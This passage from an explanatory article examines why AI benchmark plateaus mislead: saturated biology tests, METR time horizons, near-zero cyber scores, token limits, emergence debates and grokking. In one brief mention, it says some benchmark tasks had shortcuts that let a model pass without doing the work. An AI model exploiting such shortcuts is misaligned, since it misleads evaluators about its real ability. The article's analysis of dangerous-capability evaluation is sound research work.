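where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. This is the shape of the Elo formula, with a question in place of the opponent. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

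The information a question provides about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), for a given value of a. That product is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of answering correctly and 0.0196 when its chance is 98%, so about 13 of the easy questions provide as much information as one question with an even chance. Questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong cannot separate the models, although those that every model gets wrong may become useful later.

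*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND Corporation, August 2026) examined what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. The study combined item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks, which test biological knowledge that could serve both medicine and weapons. Many of the tasks no longer told models apart, but a frontier of tasks still did. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risks.

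Average scores are especially misleading when most of a benchmark's questions no longer separate models. Imagine a biology test with 100 questions, of which every recent model answers the same 80 correctly. A new model gets 60% of the other 20 right, up from its predecessor's 30%. The overall score rises only from 86% to 92%, and by the usual formula, a difference below about 9 points is not statistically significant. A report on that test would therefore describe a plateau near the top. On the 20 harder questions alone, the 30-point rise is just large enough to be significant, and those may be the questions that matter for safety.

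The RAND result is direct evidence against treating saturated biology benchmarks as a sign that the underlying ability has stopped growing. Developers who have kept the answers to each question can check for gains on the hard ones without writing a new test. The result does not show that such gains make an attack easier. The link between the difficult tasks and real harm is theoretical, and the laboratory trial that CSIS cites found no significant benefit from AI for people doing the practical work.

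### How the Epoch index chains tests together

Epoch AI uses nearly the same formula for its capabilities index, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. The expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes all at once.

The method can compare models that have never taken the same test, provided that others link them. Suppose there is an easy test and a hard test, each with a slope of 0.1 per index point, and three models with these scores:

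| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 38% | Not taken |
| Y | 73% | 27% |
| Z | Not taken | 62% |

Inverting the formula gives the distance between each model's ability and each test's difficulty. X is 5 points below the easy test and Y is 10 above it, so Y is 15 points ahead of X. Y is 10 points below the hard test and Z is 5 above it, so Z is 15 points ahead of Y and 30 ahead of X. Enough of these comparisons can extend the scale from models that did poorly on MMLU to models for which it is trivial, which is how the index could show both GPT-4's flat year and the speed-up that followed.

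Errors in test scores carry over into any link built from them. If two models are 40 and 50 points above the difficulty of the easy test, they should score 98.2% and 99.3%. On 500 questions, that difference could be due to chance. If 5% of the questions also have wrong answer keys and both models miss all of them, their scores fall to 93.3% and 94.4%. The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, so it places the models 26 and 28 points above the test's difficulty, a gap of 2 points instead of the real 10. Scores from other tests would correct some of this error, but only if those tests were hard enough to separate the two models and did not have similar faults.

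Even when every test in an index is sound, a model's single overall score can stay level while the model gets better at biology and worse at something else, or while it improves at work that none of the benchmarks cover. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the index. Since a high score doesn't guarantee competent office work, a level score may also hide gains in specialised skills.

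Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has proper units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that one point on a capability scale is always the same amount of improvement. Until someone does, Lewis argues, the data cannot show whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. The objection applies to the Epoch index because the size of its points depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Someone could stretch part of the scale, adjust the curve to match, and fit the same scores equally well.

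Stretching the scale can turn a steady rise into a slowing one, but it cannot flatten the rise completely, because two models with different abilities would still have different positions. Lewis's objection therefore weakens claims that progress has slowed or sped up more than it weakens a claim that progress has stopped. Even so, the smallest improvement a test can detect may correspond to a trivial advance on one part of the scale and a large one on another.

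### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human, which people can understand without any statistics. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works on it. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded.

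For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that is equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles item response theory, except that METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance from the human time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h came out at 12 hours, and a β of about 0.6 reproduces METR's other estimates. The curve then gives the model a 50% chance on a 12-hour task and an 80% chance on one that takes 1.2 hours.

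It also gives the model a 37% chance on a 30-hour task, and no task in the suite is longer than that. To estimate the curve precisely, METR needs tasks that the model nearly always fails, and it had hardly any left. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the version of the suite introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31. The other 26 lengths are estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four.

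Scores bunch together when an exam saturates, but the uncertainty in time-horizon estimates becomes much wider when their task suite saturates, because a model that can do nearly everything in the suite could be slightly or vastly better than the suite requires. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of more than 12. Leading models would take almost 16 months to cover that range at the pace METR measured for models since 2023, with the horizon doubling every 131 days.

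METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate, which then stood at about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. The later figure of 12 hours came after METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. Its analysis of the remaining choices includes several that would move the result again:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
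|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that anyone can read online | Falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Falls by roughly 25% to 40%, very uncertainly |

Better performance on short tasks perversely lowers the 50% horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted curve less steep. The curve then extends further towards long tasks, which raises the 50% horizon. With the short failures removed, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. If the suite had included plenty of 50-hour and 100-hour tasks, results on those tasks would have fixed the right-hand side of the curve, and failures on one-minute tasks would have mattered much less.

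The public tasks mattered mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on a handful of machine-learning research problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR considers the scores legitimate. So the drop to 7 hours probably reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate when a model can do nearly all of the suite, rather than cheating.

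On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already called the suite nearly saturated. Harder tasks are expensive to make. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Few experienced programmers can also leave their jobs for a month to attempt one.

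METR also warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the best models. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models with no estimate yet. A gap of a few months between points can mean nobody had finished testing.

### Is the trend safer than the points?

The individual horizons are uncertain, but errors that affect every model in the same way need not distort the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's own adjustments lowered them. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would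 then be too short. This possible bias has not been tested.

Changing the tasks has a larger effect than changing the statistics. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, it added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or shortcuts that let a model pass without doing the work. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Although the models themselves had not changed, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

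The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The estimated difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

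GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and o1, released in December 2024, had one of about 40 minutes. Much of that increase was within the easy stretch. If ability had grown at a constant rate, horizon growth should have slowed once the leading models passed 30 minutes, and a reader of METR's chart might have mistaken the slowdown for the start of a plateau. Instead, the horizon grew faster after 2024, so recent progress is more impressive on Fithian's scale than the chart suggests.

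### After METR added longer tasks

For METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old suite. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

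The longest task in the old suite is shorter than a 40-hour working week. In January, Cotra had forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Models would have succeeded at nearly all the old tasks, so those tasks could not have distinguished a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one. METR wrote longer tasks and found that the limit had been in the old ones.

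Models did poorly on two open-ended tasks described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's researchers considered useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so models may well be weaker at this kind of judgement than at coding. But a count of useful designs can't distinguish a model that almost produced one from a model that was far from doing so, because both score zero.

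## Scores stuck near zero

A plateau near zero on a test of a dangerous capability leaves the most room for scores to rise, and some of these plateaus have ended. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that success on hard cyber tasks set by the company Irregular had risen from near zero to roughly 60%. Developers and regulators hope for scores of zero, so a plateau there looks the most reassuring. A model that has never completed an attack seems safe, and if its successors fail too, the ability doesn't seem to be growing. A model near the top of a biology exam, by contrast, may already know enough to worry about.

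### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests give one mark for finishing a task and nothing for getting partway. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. If mistakes are independent,

P(success) = pⁿ

The table shows the results for a task with 20 steps. Each row has half the error rate of the row above it.

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Average steps completed before a mistake | Chance of no success in 50 attempts |
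|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.004% | 1.5 | 99.8% |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4.0 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7.9 | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 12.2 | Almost zero |
| 0.975 | 60% | 15.5 | Almost zero |

If a model kept halving its error rate, its score would seem to be stuck at first and then to rise suddenly. The first halving would raise the score by about one percentage point, which most tests are too small to detect, while the third would raise it by 24 points.

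Real mistakes are not independent, and a capable model may notice one and try again. If the model that is 80% reliable on each step could retry each failed step once, its reliability per step would rise to 96%, and its success rate on the whole task would rise from 1% to 44%. A task can also depend on one hard step. A model that is 99% reliable on 19 steps and 1% reliable on the last would succeed 0.8% of the time, about as often as the model that is 80% reliable throughout. But its success rate would rise to 82% if it became 99% reliable on the last step too.

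A score of zero is stronger evidence of a low success rate when it comes from more attempts. If the true success rate is r, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, roughly 3/n. No success in 50 attempts therefore rules out only rates above about 6%. It takes about 300 failures in a row to rule out rates above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1%.

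In the 20-step example, a 6% success rate corresponds to 87% reliability per step, so a model could fail 50 times in a row and still be good at most of the work. At a 5% success rate, someone who can keep trying after failures has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

Scoring each step separately recovers much of the lost information. AISI has a practice network called The Last Ones, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours to attack from start to finish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) scored models by the share of the network's 32 milestones they reached. This score would show an improvement from 10 milestones to 20 even if no model had finished. But milestones can differ greatly in difficulty, so a model that reaches 31 may still lack the skill it needs for the last.

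### Are sudden jumps an illusion?

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by researchers at Google, Stanford and elsewhere, defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. If dangerous capabilities emerge in this way, we can't predict from a long run of zeros whether the next model will have them.

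*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p. Its chance of getting all L tokens right is about p^L, but the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the average number of wrong digits from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

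Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly as they grew from 350 million to 175 billion weights. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. When they counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. The original tests had also been too small to distinguish a low success rate from zero. When the researchers generated more test questions, the small models, which had appeared unable to do the tasks, performed above chance even when only fully correct answers counted.

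In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps under the multiple-choice metric that disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump in an image model's scores by counting a picture as correctly reconstructed only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff.

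"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" does not rule out real jumps. Its argument is also less comforting for safety than the word "mirage" suggests. When an attack needs every step to work, smooth progress on the steps can still produce a sudden rise in complete successes, and that rise matters to the victims whatever its cause. If the argument is right, people can get advance warning of such a rise, but only if they measure the steps.

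### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Critics have objected both to how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps and to their conclusion. Part of the BIG-Bench analysis used an "emergence score", which divides the total rise by the median change between neighbouring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median change is 10, so the emergence score of 8.5 falls below the threshold for a jump, although the last model's score plainly jumps. The survey also lists tasks on which performance jumps even under continuous metrics, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English.

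In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested checkpoints on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all exam questions or maths problems in English and Chinese, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually.

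On the exam questions, Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they used a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the right option. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but that can happen without any gain in knowledge, for instance when a guessing model learns to spread its probability evenly over the options. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the same four tasks. Someone who had only those 28 results might have concluded that language models could not learn the tasks. The climb after the threshold was gradual, so the study is better evidence that abilities can be hard to predict than that they arrive suddenly.

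Chance differences between training runs may also explain some jumps. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of random seeds. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could do it and one that mostly couldn't. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. The share of successful runs, though, mostly grew gradually with size.

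This matters when a developer has only one run at each size. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30% and 60% at three successive sizes. The chance that all three runs fail is about 25%. If they do, the developer may report a plateau even though the chance of success has risen sixfold.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar randomness in when a skill appears during training. The study used the small open Pythia models, with ten runs at each of five sizes. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Larger models tended to make the jump earlier, but the timing varied from seed to seed.

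The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the later performance. Because the patterns came from the later checkpoint, the experiment shows what the earlier one lacked, but not that it already had the skill. Plotting the logarithm of the probability might also have given some warning, because a probability can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand and still look like zero on an ordinary chart.

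The argument was still unsettled in November 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still can't say which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, prompt or subset of questions changes, and whether a mechanism explains it.

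When scores stay at zero, a continuous score is more useful if it moves than if it stays flat. A rise means the plateau probably comes from the scoring, but if the continuous score is also flat, the model may still be below a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found.

### From no success to nearly complete success

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) took a model from no measured success on a task to nearly complete success. To get puzzles that no model could have seen in pretraining, they wrote new ones based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They also invented a small programming language for describing the factories. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red,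 blue, blue. A checker runs each program on a set of test cases and counts it as a full solution only if it passes them all.

The starting model, a 4-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures rule out an average success rate above about 0.02%. This is a much tighter limit than 50 attempts could give, but it applies only to the model before further training.

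Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward produced no improvement, because all 16 attempts at each puzzle failed and so gave no signal for updating the model. Sun and colleagues then set the reward to the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, when still fewer than 0.01% of attempts fully solved a puzzle.

After this apparent second plateau, Sun and colleagues gave the resulting model another round of training on the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, it fully solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and by the end it solved nearly all of them. They call this jump grokking.

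The number of attempts per training step helps explain why partial credit made a difference. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 programs. Even at a success rate of 0.01%, the model would produce a full solution only about once every 13 steps. Successes this rare barely show on a chart, but each one gives the pass/fail reward something to reinforce.

Partial credit showed that the model was learning something while its full score was near zero. But it levelled off hundreds of steps before the jump, so it couldn't be used to predict when or whether the jump would come. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit also rose modestly and levelled off, and the model never found a full solution. The visible difference was that full solutions were extremely rare in the first family and absent in the harder one. Telling a rate of 0.01% from zero takes about 30,000 attempts,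 which a training run can provide but an ordinary test usually doesn't.

Practice on the right related puzzles could replace partial credit. A model that first practised recognising repeated colour patterns then solved nearly all the target puzzles. Another model, which practised on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated colours as binary digits, stalled at a low score. A developer may therefore end a plateau on one task by training a model on another, without knowing in advance which tasks will help.

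Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps with a model of 14 billion weights and with a more conventional programming task, simulating balls that bounce inside moving containers. On that task, the share of problems the model fully solved rose to about 70% at around step 200. The model could then solve 60% to 70% of problems that combined two effects it had practised only separately, up from almost none. Its score on problems that required a different kind of solution stayed near zero.

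These results are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a base model can already do, since a model that succeeds less than 0.02% of the time has very little ability to sharpen. They come from tasks on which a program can check hundreds of thousands of attempts, as it can for parts of a cyberattack. A program can't check laboratory work with a pathogen this way, so a similar rise from zero to near-complete success is less plausible there.

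### Why long tasks wait for short ones

Sun and colleagues supplied the intermediate stage deliberately. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that, in a simplified model, training on a mixture of easy and hard problems can supply such a stage without anyone planning it.

In their task, the model begins in one of d possible states and must follow a list of L instructions in order. It already knows how to carry out each instruction, but must learn to find the right one at each step. It earns a reward of 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise. During much of training, the average reward is approximately

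J = 1/d + (1 − 1/d) Δ^L

The first term is the reward from lucky guesses. Δ is the model's margin at each step, meaning the probability it gives to the right next state minus the probability it gives to an unrelated wrong one. The strength of the training signal is proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ)

For a 50-step task, Δ^L is about 0.005 when the margin is 0.9 and about 0.6 when it is 0.99. While the margin is low, the model gets almost no reward and so almost no signal to improve from. Huang and colleagues prove that, at the start of training, this signal shrinks exponentially as tasks get longer. A model trained only on long tasks is therefore stuck unless it gets feedback on the intermediate steps.

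Short tasks provide a way out because they require the same skill of finding the right instruction. The model divides its attention among all the instructions, so a longer list contains more distractions. As an illustration, suppose the model gives the right instruction a relevance score of q and every other instruction a score of zero. The right instruction then receives this share of the attention:

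e^q / (e^q + L − 1)

| Relevance score q | Share of attention in a 5-step task | Share of attention in a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 53% |
| 7 | 99.6% | 96% |

As q rises from 4 to 7, the score on the short task has little room left to improve, while the long task goes from hopeless to learnable. The training signal from the short task weakens as the margin approaches 1 but doesn't disappear, so it keeps raising q after the reward for that task has levelled off.

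The main theorem describes how long the reward for the next task stays near zero. Huang and colleagues call a task mastered when its average reward reaches 99%, and they say it has a visible return at 1%. If each task length in the mixture is many times the previous one, the wait between mastering one length and getting a visible return on the next is of the order of

(L_max / η) × d^(C − 1)

L_max is the longest task, η is the size of each training update, and C is a constant that depends on the skills the model starts with. The climb from 1% to 99% then takes at most about (L_max / η) × L updates, where L is the length of the next task. With d = 100, C = 3 and L = 20, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the wait would be at least 500 times as long as the climb. A second theorem shows that the wait is much shorter when the task lengths are closer together, such as when each is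 double the last. The model then starts to improve on the next length before it finishes learning the current one.

Experiments with language models support part of this account. When Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model only to multiply pairs of five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. Models trained on mixtures with small gaps between lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, learned the lengths one after another. With larger gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, they stalled for long periods, and accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero. These results agree with the predicted wait, but they don't confirm that a jump would follow, because the runs ended before any jump on the longest numbers.

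The theory also treats length as the only source of difficulty. Real tasks may require rare knowledge or planning, which practice on shorter tasks may not provide. But if the theory applies to some dangerous capabilities, the warning signs will be hard to see. Progress towards the long task would show up as an improvement from perhaps 99% to 99.9% on short ones, where most tests are already saturated. A developer could see flat scores near 100% on short tasks and near zero on long ones while the model was still learning.

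### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

A model may also score zero on something it can already do, because the test's prompts, tools or limits don't bring out the ability. For example, Zhao and colleagues reset parts of a small Qwen model and retrained it from 80 random seeds. Some of the retrained models scored near 0% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%. These models had not relearned how to answer in the required format, so their scores were a poor measure of what they knew.

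For AI agents, which work through a task by running commands and reading the results, the limit on tokens matters a great deal. Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes what happened when researchers raised that limit:

| Measurement | Lower token limit | Higher token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber task that leading models complete 80% of the time, in human hours | About 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | About 14 hours at 50 million |
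| The same measure for one recent model | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million | About 4 hours at 50 million |
| Completing The Last Ones | No model succeeded below 30 million | At least one model succeeded at 30 million or more |

In the earlier study with Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. The limit is therefore most likely to produce zeros in tests of the longest and most worrying tasks.

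These gains came from simple methods. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit, had the model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of space, and let it submit more than one answer. In some conditions, including the cyber tests, they also told the model whether it had succeeded. An attacker can often learn this by trying the attack, but a person following a model's advice in a laboratory may wait weeks to find out. McFadyen and colleagues chose basic methods to establish a lower bound, so more specialised tools might raise the scores further.

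A low token limit can make progress look slower, as well as making models look less capable. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in the length of cyber tasks models could complete was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the lower limit understated their ability more. McFadyen and colleagues point out that an apparent plateau may reflect a limit on turns or time rather than the model's ability.

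Extra tokens rarely changed the results of cyber tests before November 2025, because models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. A developer could have correctly found that a larger token limit made no difference for an older model, then underestimated the next model by keeping the lower limit. Many attackers could also afford the larger limit. At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

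More tokens don't always raise scores. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual token limit. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not extend to all software tasks. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A score that stays at zero across a wide range of token limits is better evidence of inability than a zero at one limit, though different tools or prompts might still raise it.

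A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software around it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds for this reason, and that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it evaluated. It also cites Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of 4,766 papers, which found that the median paper was 10.85 ECI points behind the best models available when its authors ran their tests, or about nine months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A published score of zero may therefore come from a model that was well behind the best available at the time.

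There is no sharp boundary between bringing out an ability and teaching a new one. Sun and colleagues' 4-billion-weight model needed about 550 training steps to get from no measured success to the jump in its score, which would take less than two days on their 16 GPUs. If a company keeps a model's weights private and controls all further training, it may be reasonable to test the model without training it further first. But if anyone can download the weights, a score of zero from such a test applies only to people who use the model as released.

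## Grokking and learning hidden by a flat curve

Sun and colleagues call their jump in reinforcement learning "grokking", a word they borrowed from an earlier discovery. In the original experiments, a network learned its training examples almost perfectly, kept failing on unseen examples for a very long time, and then learned to answer those too. Training accuracy stayed flat near 100% for almost the entire run.

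### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. For instance, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, and 98 wraps round to 1. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 50 comes after 49. The full table has 9,312 equations, and they trained the network on a random half.

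The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the unseen half of the equations, it showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy approached 100% only after nearly a million. At 512 equations per step, the paper's usual setting, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training set. The loss on unseen equations also got worse for most of the plateau. A researcher who stopped the run at 50,000 steps could reasonably have concluded that the network could only memorise.

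The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a task of combining rearrangements of five objects, when the training set covered 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point removed raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Cutting the training set from 30% to 25% would therefore make that time five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose closer together in time.

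Not every network that memorises goes on to generalise. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, Power and colleagues saw no generalisation within their training budget, even when they trained on 95% of the table. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, points out that the usual training metrics cannot show whether a network is about to generalise or never will.

### How a network learns to add

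Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one such network learns. Their one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted the training pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 passes through them. The finished network adds by rotating around a circle:

1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
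2. It combines the positions of a and b to get the position of their sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.
4. It does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores.

Sums above 112 continue round the circle, so the network needs no separate step for the remainder. It needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five frequencies had equal weight, that wrong answer would score about 1.4 in total and the correct one would score 5.

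Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others.

They then went back through the training run with two new measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the rotation algorithm starts to work. Excluded loss removes those frequencies, so it shows how well the network does without the algorithm. Both changed steadily before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, and Nanda and colleagues used them to divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs. It then builds the rotation algorithm while still relying on its memorised answers. In the last phase, which they call cleanup, weight decay removes what is left of the memorised answers. (Weight decay is a common training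 setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.)

Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped during cleanup, after the network had learned the algorithm. So for much of the plateau, the network was acquiring an ability that did not yet show in its accuracy on those pairs.

### Why generalisation comes late

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the delay, and these make different predictions.

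| Explanation | What causes the delay | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Competing circuits | The general solution is more efficient than memorising but takes longer to learn | With too little training data, a network that has generalised can go back to memorising |
| Shrinking weights | The weights start out too large, and weight decay takes time to shrink them | Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay will shorten the delay |
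| Slow features | The output layer fits the training examples before earlier layers have learned general features | The features will improve before accuracy on unseen examples does |

In the circuit explanation, memorising requires larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a general algorithm requires the same weights however many examples there are. Below some amount of data, memorising therefore requires smaller weights, and weight decay favours it. Varma and colleagues used this reasoning in 2023 to predict two effects that nobody had reported. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised loses the ability when it trains further on a much smaller dataset. In "semi-grokking", a network generalises late and only partly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that experiments confirmed both predictions, which supports the explanation better than if it had been fitted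 to the results afterwards.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit its training data easily, but only a narrower range of sizes gives a low loss on unseen data. If the weights start at α times the right size and weight decay shrinks them by a fraction λ at each step, they reach that range after roughly (ln α)/λ steps. With α = 8 and λ = 0.001, this takes about 2,080 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the number of steps, while doubling the starting size adds only about 690. By adjusting such conditions, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic.

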